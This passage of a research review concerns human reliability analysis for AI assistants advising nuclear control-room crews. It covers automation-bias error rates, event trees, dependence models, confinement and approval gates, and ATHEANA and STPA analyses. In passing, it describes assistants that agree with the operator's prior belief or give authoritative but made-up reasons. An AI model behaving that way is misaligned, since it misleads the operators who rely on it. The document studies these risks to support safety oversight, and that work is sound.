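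Each condition could become another term in the model, but the groups would soon be too small to estimate error rates, which is a practical form of the reference-class problem. Perceived support splits the 48 decisions into groups of 23 and 25. Adding experience, confidence and how the assistant was introduced, with two levels each, would leave about three decisions per group.

It still seems better to read perceived support as a missing condition. The difference between error rates of 65% and 8% tells us something about how people fail, and an analyst who knows it can predict which way the pooled rate will move when the assistant changes. But Chanda and colleagues measured that condition in one specialty, with one answer format and without randomising it. Their results are enough to reject 0.354 as a general constant, but not to replace it with 0.652 and 0.08.

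### Getting used to an assistant that is mostly right

All these rates come from people who had just started using the assistant. Stein argues that reliance grows with use, because people who check a mostly correct aid nearly always find no error and so learn to check less, an effect known as learned carelessness. If so, a 95% accurate aid may do the most harm after its users have stopped looking for the 5% of answers that are wrong, and how well people check a tool's output when it is introduced may not predict how well they check it two years later. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted regulatory review is limited.

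Under the mixture formula, drift of this kind could change the error rate even if the software stays the same. Chanda and colleagues made physicians rate every passage before they could continue, but a busy user who has found the citations reliable for months may stop reading them and assume that they support the answer. For that user, s is in effect 1, and the rate of abandoning a right answer would be about 0.65 instead of 0.35. The physicians also had to give their own answer before they saw CORA's. Stein recommends the same sequence for reviewers when AI conclusions are important to safety, but an operator who opens a chat window first will have no answer of their own to defend.

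Jones and colleagues provide a partial test, and their results show a more complicated pattern than slowly growing trust. Students had five conversations with an assistant that was right in all, half or none of the first four. They relied on it heavily from the start. When students learned the correct answer after each round, the always-right assistant's success rate in changing their minds rose from 80% to 95% over four rounds, while the always-wrong assistant's fell from 56% to 35%. Without that feedback, the rates showed no clear trend, and in the fifth round the two assistants were about equally persuasive, at 90% and 89%. When the study was repeated with students randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, a good record again made a difference only with feedback.

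People may therefore rely too much on an assistant even before it has given months of good service, and a bad record may not deter them if they never learn of it. How much feedback a control-room operator would get depends on the question. Plant instruments may soon reveal a wrong diagnosis, but a slightly wrong explanation of a procedure could go unnoticed for years. Five conversations averaging little more than a minute each cannot rule out the slower change that Stein describes.

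De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions. One of the few exceptions is a field study of logistics professionals, whose trust in an AI planning system grew over time although they recognised its imperfections.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of participants' conversational behaviour. Signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. Participants questioned the AI most often in the middle of the experiment and somewhat more often at the end than at the beginning, which fits poorly with the idea that they grew steadily more careless.

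Records of real use are consistent with Stein's argument but have several possible explanations. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of its coding tool let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users may have become complacent or correctly learned that the tool is reliable. The tool also improved over the period. None of these long-term figures separates agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice, so they cannot show whether the conditional error rate rose.

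To find out, researchers would have to give the same people wrong answers at intervals over months or years. Stein similarly proposes inserting deliberate errors for reviewers and recording how many they catch. A plant could do this during simulator training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.35 to 0.54, it would need about 110 inserted errors in each period, more than twice the 48 cases behind the original figure. The test would also affect what it measures, because crews who learned afterwards which answers had been wrong would get the kind of feedback that reduced reliance on the always-wrong assistant. Stein reports that pilots become less prone to over-reliance when their training includes deliberate automation failures.

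## A nuclear proposal: event trees with bounded estimates for AI advice

The physicians' error rates describe what people do when given a wrong answer. A plant's risk model also has to account for how often the assistant is wrong and how often operators reject correct advice. Michael Hildebrandt (2026), of the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway, proposes a way to include all three in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The proposal appears in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, which draws on six reports he wrote about AI systems for nuclear plants. The same wiki contains the unsigned web page that listed following wrong advice and overriding correct advice as new human failure events.

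Hildebrandt's fifth report covers human reliability analysis (HRA). Its full text does not appear to be public, but the wiki has a summary, *Report 5*, which carries the wiki's general caveat that all values are illustrative. Hildebrandt recommends using pessimistic screening values until nuclear data exist.

### Four branches

An event tree is a diagram that splits wherever an accident could go one way or another. In *PSA Integration*, Hildebrandt adds two splits at each point where an operator receives advice: the advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows or overrides it. The scheme needs the probability q that the advice is wrong, the probability f that the operator follows wrong advice, and the probability o that the operator overrides right advice.

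| Advice | Operator | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Success | (1 − q)(1 − o) |
| Right | Overrides | Possible error | (1 − q)o |
| Wrong | Follows | Possible error | qf |
| Wrong | Overrides | Success | q(1 − f) |

If every possible error counts as an actual one, then

P(error) = qf + (1 − q)o.

The wiki pages do not give values for these terms, so the inputs below are illustrative. Suppose q lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and o between 0.01 and 0.05. For f, the dermatologists' two rates of abandoning a right answer, 0.08 and 0.652, can serve as the ends of the range, although nobody knows whether reactor operators would behave similarly. The lowest values give

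0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011,

and the highest give

0.1 × 0.652 + 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11.

Suppose a steam generator tube ruptures 0.003 times a year, and a backup that could compensate for the crew's error fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying the three terms gives a sequence frequency of about 3 in 10 million to 3 in 1 million per year. This tenfold range is narrow for HRA, but it reflects only the chosen inputs. The wiki's page on human reliability analysis limits such values to demonstrating methods and relative sensitivities, and excludes them from safety cases.

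Hildebrandt reports that in a preliminary sensitivity analysis, two factors dominated the uncertainty: the assistant's reliability (q) and the operator's tendency to follow it without checking (f). With the inputs above, they dominate only near the top of the range. Starting from the lowest values, the error probability rises from 0.011 to 0.016 if f alone is raised to 0.652, to 0.017 if q alone is raised to 0.1, and to 0.050 if o alone is raised to 0.05. Raising o has the largest effect because a good assistant is nearly always right, so operators have far more opportunities to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice.

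Hildebrandt's screening rule is to use pessimistic values of reliability and automation bias, but it omits o. This omission matters because physicians in the dermatology experiment ended up wrong in 10.4% of decisions where the assistant was right, twice the highest value of o assumed here. Entering 0.104 for o raises the top of the range from 0.11 to 0.16.

An analyst can't choose f and o independently either, because the operator does not know which branch applies. If operators could not tell right advice from wrong at all and followed 65% of it, they would also override 35% of the right advice. With q at 0.1, the error probability would be 0.38. The estimate of 0.11 therefore assumes that operators can tell the difference reasonably well, following 95% of right advice but only 65% of wrong advice.

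### When assuming the worst is enough

An analyst who has no data on f can set it to 1, which means that operators follow every piece of wrong advice. The formula becomes

P(error) = q + (1 − q)o.

Whether a bounded estimate is enough depends on the decision. In the tube-rupture example, the frequency of the sequence is 0.00003 a year even if the crew always fails. If the regulator's limit for the sequence were 0.0001 a year, an analyst could show that the sequence meets it without data on the assistant or the crew.

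With a limit of 0.00001, the crew's error probability has to stay below one third. If f is 1 and o is 0.05, q has to stay below about 0.30. An assistant that was wrong a quarter of the time would meet the limit even if crews believed everything it told them, so analysts wouldn't need to measure f.

With a limit of 0.000001, the error probability has to stay below 0.033. If o is 0.01, an assistant with a q of 0.02 passes even with f set to 1, but an assistant with a q of 0.1 passes only if an analyst can show that f is below about 0.24. If o is 0.05 and q is 0.1, rejected good advice alone contributes 0.045, so the total exceeds 0.033 whatever the value of f. Trials to measure f are therefore worth running only in some cases, and an analyst can identify those cases before running any.

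Hildebrandt proposes a different test, which is whether the assistant gives a net benefit even under pessimistic assumptions. That requires an error probability for the same crew without the assistant, u. With f at 1, the assistant helps if

q < (u − o) / (1 − o).

This condition is almost impossible to satisfy for routine diagnoses. SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.01 for an unassisted diagnosis, and if o is also 0.01, the right-hand side is zero. Even the most favourable inputs above, with f at 0.08, give 0.0107, which is no improvement on 0.01.

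The test is easier to pass where crews do badly without the assistant. In the complex tube rupture at Halden, half the crews missed the deadline for isolating the damaged generator. With u at 0.5 and o at 0.05, the assistant would help as long as it was wrong less than 47% of the time, however gullible the crew. But the analyst would need q for that particular accident, because an assistant working without the usual radiation indications, as those crews did, could be wrong far more often than it is on average. Setting f to 1 removes the need to study the crew's trust and leaves q to measure, which is usually easier.

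### Consultations that do not fit the tree

The formula for P(error) is true by definition if each consultation falls into exactly one branch and the two branches marked as possible errors are the only ways to fail. Real consultations can break both conditions.

Overriding wrong advice does not guarantee success, for example. An operator might rightly reject the assistant's diagnosis and then settle on a different wrong one. If this happens in 30% of such cases, the error probability given wrong advice is

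0.08 + 0.92 × 0.3 ≈ 0.36,

more than four times the 0.08 that the tree would use. The dermatology rates have exactly this limitation, because they cover only physicians who had the right answer to begin with. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an operator who overrides right advice may find another action that works.

Partly right answers are harder to classify. An assistant might correctly identify a tube rupture but name the wrong steam generator, or name the right one and fail to mention that a steam line has also broken. The analyst could add a third category. Suppose that 80% of replies are right, 15% partly right and 5% wrong, and that crews fail after 2%, 20% and 60% of them respectively. The total is

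0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.076.

An analyst who counted the partly right replies as right, and kept the 2% failure rate for right advice, would get 0.049. Counting them as wrong, with the 60% rate, would give 0.136. Two categories would still give the correct total if the analyst measured the failure rates using the same categories and the same mix of replies. The error comes from taking rates for clearly right or clearly wrong answers, such as the illustrative f values, and applying them to partly right ones.

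If the operator asks follow-up questions, the analyst must decide which reply to score. If the tree splits four ways at every reply, five replies produce 4⁵ = 1,024 paths, most of which would never have any data. The analyst could instead treat the consultation as one unit and score the advice as it stood when the crew acted, much as the Oxford researchers scored only the final decision. This keeps the tree small, but q then depends on what the operator asked and left out, so the analyst can no longer measure it by testing the assistant alone.

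The advice can also change what the operator looks at. An operator who suspects a tube rupture would normally check the water level in each generator, but may not after reading a convincing explanation of a faulty radiation monitor. Stein reports that even highly accurate systems lead experts to consider fewer hypotheses. Overriding the advice counts in the tree as evidence of independent judgment, but being able to override it depends on having looked at something the assistant did not suggest.

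The four branches leave out some of the failures Hildebrandt lists on the *IDHEAS-ECA* page. After many low-value messages, an operator may stop paying attention to the assistant and miss a real warning, neither following nor overriding it. An operator may also notice that the assistant disagrees with the crew's assessment and accept or dismiss its advice, when it would be safer to find out why they disagree. Investigating the disagreement would be a third option at the second split, and probably the one a plant would most want to encourage.

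Delay may matter more than any of these. In the earlier example, five minutes of typing and reading raised the probability of running out of time from 0.07 to 0.26, an increase larger than the tree's highest estimate for all errors due to advice. The generator could overfill even if the assistant were right and the crew followed its advice. An analyst can add a term for time, as IDHEAS-ECA does, but a bound calculated from the four branches alone does not bound the crew's probability of failure.

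### Fitting the tree into existing methods

In *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, Hildebrandt proposes that analysts use three established methods in turn: ATHEANA to look for dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the crew's thinking could fail, and SPAR-H to calculate the human error probability.

He considers IDHEAS-ECA the most natural of the three to extend because its "teamwork" function already covers interaction among crew members, and the assistant could count as another member. The wiki entry seems to mix two methods. It lists IDHEAS-ECA as NUREG-2199, which describes a separate NRC method for accidents that start inside a plant running at power. The NRC published IDHEAS-ECA as NUREG-2256 in 2022. In a July 2026 conference paper, Hildebrandt cites the correct number and lists the fifth function as coordination between teams. An assistant in the control room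 works within one team, so the extension is less natural than the wiki suggests. The functions for understanding and deciding seem a better place for the assistant.

SPAR-H fits the tree less well. On the *SPAR-H* page, Hildebrandt suggests adding the assistant's reliability and the operator's trust as two more multipliers. A multiplier scales the crew's own error probability, but wrong advice adds errors that the crew would not have made. Suppose the crew's error probability for an easy diagnosis is 0.001, and the analyst applies a multiplier of 5 for an assistant of doubtful reliability, giving 0.005. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and operators follow 65% of its wrong answers, the probability of those errors alone is 0.0065. The lower the crew's own error probability, the more a multiplier will understate the effect of bad advice.

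There is also little evidence to base a multiplier on. *Performance Shaping Factors* contrasts the standard factors, which have decades of evidence behind them, with the AI factors, which have none. Hildebrandt expects specific wrong recommendations to be more dangerous than vague ones, so a single multiplier for "reliability" would miss part of what makes an answer persuasive.

### One assistant advising on several steps

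A crew that diagnoses a tube rupture must also isolate the steam generator, cool the reactor system and lower its pressure. If the crew consults the same assistant at each step, errors at different steps can be correlated. Hildebrandt treats the operator and assistant as partly dependent, since they use the same plant data and the assistant influences the operator, but the operator can still disagree.

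Analysts usually handle dependence between errors with five levels from THERP. Each level has a formula for the probability of a second error, given that the first has happened. In the table, p is the probability of the second error when nothing links it to the first, and each error has a probability of 0.05 on its own.

| Dependence | Second error, given the first | With p = 0.05 | Both errors |
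|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.098 | 0.0049 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.186 | 0.0093 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.525 | 0.026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

With high dependence, the chance of both errors is 0.05 × 0.525 ≈ 0.026, about ten times the 0.0025 that an analyst would get by assuming independence. Reducing p hardly lowers the chance of the second error after the first, which would still be about one half even if p were 0.001.

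*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) warns analysts against applying these dependence levels automatically to whole human failure events. The levels were developed in THERP for small subtasks, such as turning neighbouring switches. For larger actions, the guidance treats dependence as the exception and asks for a psychological reason to assume it, typically a wrong understanding of the accident that persists from one action to the next. New information from any source can break the dependence. The guidance predates chatbots, but several of its examples of a compelling reason apply to a mistaken assistant, including misleading feedback and an incorrect assessment of the situation. An assistant whose earlier replies remain in its context may also keep supporting its first diagnosis, in which case a crew that asks it for a second opinion gets little new information.

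The four-branch inputs can give a rough idea of how much dependence this would create. Suppose the assistant's understanding of the accident is either right or wrong throughout, and the crew decides afresh at each of two steps whether to follow it. The probability of two errors is then

qf² + (1 − q)o².

With the highest inputs, the probability of both errors is 0.045, compared with 0.012 if the errors were independent. The probability of a second error after a first is then about 0.41, which lies between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence. With the lowest inputs, this conditional probability is about 0.015, close to independence. If a crew that accepts the wrong diagnosis once keeps accepting it, the conditional probability with the highest inputs rises to about 0.61, slightly above the high level. An analyst therefore cannot assign a level of dependence to "using an AI assistant"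 in general, because the level depends on the same uncertain quantities as the error probability.

SPAR-H has no place for this calculation. Its dependence levels link one human action to the next, but Hildebrandt points out that an operator's error can depend on whether the previous action was right, whether the advice was right and how the operator responded to it. He describes this as a structural limitation that new multipliers cannot fix. A newer NRC model accounts for how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions. This is closer to what an analyst needs, since a crew that has isolated the wrong generator will also describe the plant differently to the assistant.

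A method from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, may suit the problem better. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts look for a cause that could make a whole group of actions fail and enter it in the risk model as a single event. Risk models already treat pumps this way when one design fault could disable several of them. The analyst must briefly explain in writing how the shared failure would happen, which often suggests a remedy such as better training.

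The shared event here could be that the assistant misdiagnoses the accident and the crew believes it. Its probability is qf, or 0.065 with the highest inputs, and it would cause every action that relies on the diagnosis to fail. The analyst would not have to choose a level of dependence for each pair of actions.

An assistant would, however, weaken two of the method's assumptions. Thornsbury and colleagues require the shared events to be independent of each other, which is hard to defend if crews consult one assistant about everything. They also count on outside help to correct a crew that is working on the wrong problem. For this failure they recommend a probability of 0.0005 if the crew has less than an hour and 0.00005 if it has longer, because extra staff and the emergency response team may arrive. If the emergency team asks the same assistant what is wrong, the extra time may reduce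 the probability by much less than a factor of ten.

### Bye's case for keeping the risk model

Hildebrandt's colleague at IFE, Bye, is less inclined to think that AI calls for new methods. He argues that the basic questions of PRA do not depend on the plant's technology, so the safety requirements and the need for a risk model stay the same. He asks whether an AI-based support system would create failure modes that ordinary automation does not, and answers "Maybe not," because what matters is the human's role in relation to the technology. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so analysts can still use them.

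This holds up well for defining the failure, since the crew must still isolate the correct generator in time, whoever suggested it. It is less convincing for the probability. Hildebrandt concludes that all three methods he examined need extending, and Bye does not explain where an analyst would get a value for f. A reader can accept Bye's argument that the risk model must have a number and still doubt that existing methods can supply a good one.

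The tree also quantifies Bye's contrast between 94% correct answers and failure rates near one in a million. If q is 0.06 and crews follow all advice, right or wrong, the error probability is 0.06, and the tube-rupture sequence would occur about 1.8 times in a million years. Operators' own error probabilities are also far above one in a million. Whaley and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.0001 as the typical range for actions after an accident has begun, and suggest 0.00001 as the lowest believable value for a single action. They note that at about one in a million, the analyst would have to include the chance that the operator has a heart attack.

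Bye's main conclusion is that AI must not operate in the control loop without human oversight. He wants designers to decide the human's role early and test it in simulators.

He also suggests what he calls a wild idea, having a language model give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. In the tree, the plant would deliberately raise q in the hope of lowering f. If q rose from 0.06 to 0.20, f would have to fall from 0.65 to below 0.20 to keep the number of followed errors from rising, and operators might also reject more good advice. The idea seems much safer in training than during an accident.

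### Confining the assistant

Bye's more practical suggestion is to confine the AI. He describes a machine-learning controller in the chemical industry that regulates the level of a tank, a task for which a conventional controller could not be used. Its inputs and outputs are limited, so engineers can test it for its intended use, and separate safety systems can deal with the consequences of a failure. He also refers to designs in which the safety claim rests on traditional systems running alongside the AI. Such designs would not require proof that the AI itself is reliable.

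A control-room assistant could work similarly. The plant computer, instead of the operator, would send it a fixed set of readings, and the assistant would have to choose one of twenty listed faults or answer "cannot tell". Hildebrandt makes a related argument about language models that help risk analysts. He expects fewer errors if the model must produce small, structured outputs that a reviewer or a program can check.

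Confining the model to a list of answers would remove most of the difficulty with q. A simulator could generate thousands of sets of readings, nobody would have to predict how operators word their questions, and a program could score each answer. By the formula used for software, about 300 independent trials without a failure would support an upper bound of 0.01. The answers would also fit the four branches much better, since a choice from a list is either right or wrong and operators could not ask follow-up questions.

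Confinement would not measure f and might raise it. If Hildebrandt is right that specific wrong advice is more dangerous than vague advice, crews could find a one-line diagnosis harder to resist than a hesitant paragraph. Suppose confinement halves q from 0.10 to 0.05, but f rises from 0.30 to 0.65. The contribution from followed errors goes from 0.030 to 0.033, so the more accurate assistant is no safer. The plant would still have to test the confined assistant with crews, though these trials would be easier to design because researchers could show every crew the same wrong answer.

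The greater drawback is that confinement makes the tool less useful. Crews most need help with accidents that nobody foresaw, and those are not on the list. The tool's best available answer is then "cannot tell", and the operators must fall back on their procedures. Confinement also works only if it is complete. Bye gives the example of a language model that searches reports of past incidents for engineers outside the control room. That use raises few regulatory concerns, but if somebody connects the model to a system that advises operators during an event, it needs the same scrutiny as any other control-room adviser. An ordinary chat window next to the confined tool would also give operators a source of unconfined advice.

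### A live threshold instead of an average

Hildebrandt and Bye both treat the human error probability as something analysts calculate in advance. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University that calculates the probability while the operator is working and uses the result to set how much the AI may do.

The system first identifies the fault from plant data and maps the written procedure onto the control screens, which limits what its language models can propose. A simulated operator then works through the steps to estimate how long they will take, and this gives the probability of running out of time. A language model rates the working conditions according to IDHEAS-ECA and estimates the probability of a mistake. A "safety gate" combines the two probabilities. If the risk is low, the system may help with minor tasks such as finding the right screen.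 If the risk exceeds a threshold, it can only suggest actions and explain the risk, and a human must approve each action.

Xiao and colleagues do not state the threshold. They tested the system with graduate students who carried out a shutdown procedure under time pressure on a reactor simulator. They say they recruited three students but later refer to six participants. Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched the students' recorded actions and that the workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. Neither result tests the error probabilities. To test those, Xiao and colleagues would have needed to count errors among far more people and compare the counts with the predictions.

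The number has to be more accurate for live use than for a PRA. An analyst who averages over years of operation can tolerate overestimates on some occasions and underestimates on others, but the gate acts on a single estimate. If the threshold were 0.05 and the system estimated a true risk of 0.12 as 0.04, it would relax its restrictions at the wrong moment, even if its estimates were accurate on average. Speed is also a problem, because the language model's assessment can take up to 150 seconds, half the time the Halden crews had to close off the leaking relief valve.

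The gate may also be least effective when the risk is highest. A high error probability can mean that the operator is overloaded or confused, and the system then asks that same operator to approve its suggestions. Approval prevents the AI from acting alone, but an overloaded operator is probably less likely to notice a wrong suggestion. So f in the event tree could rise just as the gate starts to rely on the operator to keep it low.

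## A qualitative analysis of the assistant, and Hollnagel's objection to error probabilities

Event trees, multipliers and live thresholds all depend on the assumption that a crew's failure has a probability worth estimating. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist known for his work on safety in complex systems, rejects that assumption. In *Human Reliability Assessment in Context* (2005), he argues that human reliability analysis (HRA) rests on an unstated premise that "human error" is a meaningful concept and belongs to individual actions. He writes that analysts acquired this premise when they extended probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) from equipment to people. If he is right, the objection applies to every human error probability (HEP), including one for a crew with an assistant.

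### Why Hollnagel distrusts error probabilities

People usually decide that an action was an error after they know how things turned out. Hollnagel made this point with René Amalberti in a 2001 workshop paper. A 1992 incident at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska illustrates it. A safety valve failed to close, and the reactor was losing coolant. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, so the operators thought the water was further from boiling than it was. They followed their procedure and shut down two of the three safety injection pumps.

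In *Human errors of commission revisited*, a 1997 technical note, Dougherty calls this a "classical" error of commission. He also thinks nobody could reasonably say that the operator who trusted the gauge had made an error. He allows that the event could count as an omission instead, since the crew did not increase injection when the plant needed it. One official review complimented the crew on its teamwork.

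Error statistics have the same problem. French and colleagues describe a survey of drinking-water incidents that attributed 38% of the contributing conditions to human error and another 36% to latent design errors. Counting designers' mistakes as human error would raise the human share to 74%.

Hollnagel next argues that human work cannot be divided into parts and assessed piece by piece the way a machine can. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and expect roughly the same failure rate once it is in a pipe, but an operator reading a gauge is affected by what the operator expects to see and by what colleagues say about it. At Fort Calhoun, the shift technical adviser noticed that the pressure gauges disagreed and told the senior operator, who believed the panel operator instead because they normally worked together. That failure is hard to assign to any one step in a list of tasks. The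 Oxford trial supports this argument, since plausible values for the separate steps would have badly underestimated how often whole consultations failed.

Hollnagel concludes from accident studies that failures depend on context, and that the variability of the context, not the HEP, is the "much sought for signal". The leaking relief valve at Halden, where a false indicator separated the crews that failed from those that succeeded, is a clear example. Hollnagel expects his conclusion to affect PRA itself, and other researchers have moved in his direction. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) favours looking at failures of whole systems over individual error.

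### Replies from the risk model

An analyst can define failure in a PRA by the state of the plant, as in the running example, without deciding whether anyone erred. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) takes this approach, and EDF's MERMOS takes a similar one. According to Le Bot and Pesme (2014), in *Organising Human and Organisational Reliability*, MERMOS attributes failure to the collective operation of the plant and measures it against what the plant needed rather than against the procedure. A crew that follows every written step can therefore still fail.

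The point about decomposition is a strong argument against task-based quantification, but it does not apply to a frequency that researchers measure over whole consultations, as the Oxford team did.

Context can enter the calculation as a condition. The NRC's formula adds up the contexts in which an accident might unfold:

P(failure) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action | context).

In the guide's worked example, a crew has to start an emergency form of cooling and keep it running. Nine times in ten the accident unfolds as expected. The crew then fails to start the cooling with a probability of 0.01 and stops it too early with a probability of 0.0001. One time in ten, a crowd of unrelated faults and alarms distracts the crew, and the two probabilities rise to 0.1 and 0.01. The total is

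0.9 × 0.0101 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02,

and more than half of it comes from the rarer context.

Suppose Hollnagel's claim holds in its most extreme form, and the context completely determines whether a crew fails. The probability of failure in any given context is then 0 or 1, and the formula gives the total probability of the contexts in which crews fail. There is still an error probability, but it comes from the situation instead of the crew. The dispute over software reached the same conclusion, with the probability coming from the varying inputs.

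Someone still has to list the contexts and estimate how often each arises. In *NUREG-1624, Revision 1* (1999), the NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, approved of the shift from "human error" to context. But they warned that, although analysts can estimate the likelihood of plant conditions, the probabilities of performance shaping factors are much harder to evaluate. A chat assistant adds to the difficulty because its reply is part of the context and does not exist until the operator has typed the question. Hollnagel's objection does not seem to prove that HEPs are meaningless, but it is sound advice about where analysts should spend their time.

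### ATHEANA and the search for misleading situations

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) is the NRC's attempt to follow that advice within a PRA. Its developers started from real accidents, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the crash of an Air Florida jet into a bridge in Washington after ice on a pressure probe made the engines' thrust look higher than it was. The people involved had plenty of training, but they went wrong because their training and procedures did not fit the situation or because their instrument readings were misleading. Such a situation is an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and human circumstances that makes a wrong action likely.

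The guide sets out nine steps. The analyst

1. defines the issue;
2. sets the scope of the analysis;
3. describes the accident as the PRA assumes it will unfold;
4. defines the human failure event and the unsafe actions that could cause it;
5. looks for weaknesses in procedures, training, displays and habits;
6. searches for plausible deviations from the assumed accident that would exploit those weaknesses;
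7. asks whether the crew would notice and recover in time;
8. has experts estimate the HEPs;
9. enters the results in the PRA.

In the running example, the question is whether the assistant makes it more likely that alternative cooling will not be running in time. In the assumed accident, the alarms are ambiguous, the operator reports the whole panel, and the assistant gives a sound reply. The crew could still act unsafely by not starting the cooling because they believe an instrument is faulty, or by starting it and then switching it off after the assistant calls the readings normal. The second would be an error of commission, which many risk models leave out.

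The analyst might note as weaknesses that operators type what they happen to have noticed, and that people give more weight to the first data they see than to later data. The guide's example of a weak procedure gives the crew little reason to return to an earlier step when conditions change. A crew that has set aside "loss of cooling" on the assistant's advice might not come back to it.

The search for deviations is the heart of the method. The analyst goes through a list of guide words, borrowed in style from hazard studies in the chemical industry, and asks how each could apply to the accident. They transfer to a conversation surprisingly well:

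- "Part of": the operator reports only some of the alarms.
- "Late": the reply arrives after the water level has fallen, and describes the plant as it was five minutes ago.
- "As well as": an unrelated compressor alarm gets into the question, and the assistant builds its diagnosis around it.
- "Repeated": the operator asks again in the same conversation, gets the same answer and takes it for confirmation.

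The guide also lists patterns that mislead experienced people. In a "garden path" problem, the early evidence points strongly to something simple, and the symptoms that contradict it appear after the crew has stopped looking. If the assistant fluently explained the first few alarms, it could make this problem much worse.

The *ATHEANA* page of Hildebrandt's wiki treats AI advice as a new category of error-forcing context. The advice sounds authoritative and comes with detailed reasons, which may be entirely made up. The assistant may also agree with whatever the operator already believed. The page suggests asking which plant conditions could cause wrong advice, how the advice would combine with the operator's expectations, and what would stop the operator from recognising the error. These are good questions, and an analyst can start answering them without a probability.

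### STPA and the control loop

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that begins with control instead of accident sequences and assigns no probabilities. In STPA, an accident results from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that lead to them, then draws the control structure, showing who can act on the process and what feedback they receive. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could occur, paying particular attention to what the controller believes.

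In the invented plant, the loss is a damaged core and the hazardous state is a core without enough cooling. The crew controls the cooling system with switches and monitors it with instruments. The assistant cannot act on the plant and is part of a side loop, in which the operator sends it a description and receives an interpretation.

One example of a control action is "start alternative cooling". Not taking it is unsafe if normal cooling is lost and the backup pumps have failed. Taking it after the core has begun to uncover is also unsafe, as is stopping it before another cooling source has taken over. Starting it needlessly could be unsafe if, for example, the crew has to lower the reactor pressure first.

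Suppose the crew does not start the cooling because it believes an instrument is faulty. It believes this because the assistant said so. The assistant said so because the operator's message left out the one pressure reading that suggested otherwise. The operator left it out because the chat window has no link to plant data and nothing prompted for the reading. A plant could intervene at any of these points.

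The control structure in STPA also includes people who never enter the control room, such as the supplier who replaces the model and the manager who decides what operators may ask it. An analyst who works outward from an accident sequence could easily miss an update that the supplier made the week before. But ATHEANA starts from a risk model, so the analyst already knows that the action matters to the risk of core damage, whereas an analyst using STPA may not know this because STPA doesn't require a risk model.

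### When wrong advice would look right

The table applies both methods to the invented plant. It is an illustration, and no published analysis of a real assistant lies behind it.

| Context | Why wrong advice would look right | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The operator leaves out a pressure reading | The reply fits everything the operator typed | The plant computer adds a fixed set of readings to every question |
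| The operator mentions suspecting a faulty instrument | The reply agrees with the operator's first impression | The operator records a diagnosis before asking and keeps it out of the question |
| One failed sensor feeds both the panel and the assistant | The panel and the reply agree | Someone checks an independent instrument of a different kind |
| The reply cites a genuine procedure for a different fault | The citation is real | A second operator compares the procedure's entry conditions with the panel |
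| The plant changes after the reply | The advice was right when it arrived | The crew repeats the diagnosis from the panel at fixed intervals |
| The crew and the emergency centre ask the same assistant | Two groups seem to have reached the same view separately | One qualified person works without the assistant and can halt the response |

EDF already has something like the last safeguard. Le Bot and Pesme describe a safety engineer who watches the reactor's main variables throughout an incident. If the variables deteriorate, the engineer tells the operators to stop what they are doing and change procedure or take emergency action.

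Most of these measures are cheap, and a plant could adopt them immediately without agreeing on any HEP, but they might not work. Fort Calhoun had independent pressure gauges, but they were on a back panel out of the crew's sight, and the adviser who found the discrepancy was overruled. An instrument check therefore needs a named person responsible for it and a rule for what to do when readings conflict. Recording a diagnosis first is not enough either. The dermatologists in the CORA experiment answered first and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong.

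### The limits of a list

A plant manager who can afford two of the six safeguards this year cannot use the table to decide which two, because a context matters only in proportion to how often it arises and how badly crews perform when it does.

An example in the NRC's guide shows how much this can matter. An accident sequence occurs once in 100,000 years, and under ordinary conditions the crew's HEP is 0.005, so core damage follows about 5 times in 100 million years. Suppose unrelated alarms distract the crew half the time, a quarter of the plant's crews are slow and methodical, and the HEP is 0.3 when both are true. This context alone contributes about 38 cases of core damage in 100 million years, more than seven times the ordinary figure. But if only one crew in a hundred were that slow, it would contribute 1.5, less than a third of the ordinary figure. A purely qualitative analyst would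 describe both cases as a slow crew with distracting alarms.

An analyst also cannot add up a list of contexts and compare the total with a limit. In the invented plant, the sequence stays below 0.00001 per year only if h is below 0.1. The table lists six reasons why h might be too high, but an analyst cannot use it to determine whether h is above 0.1.

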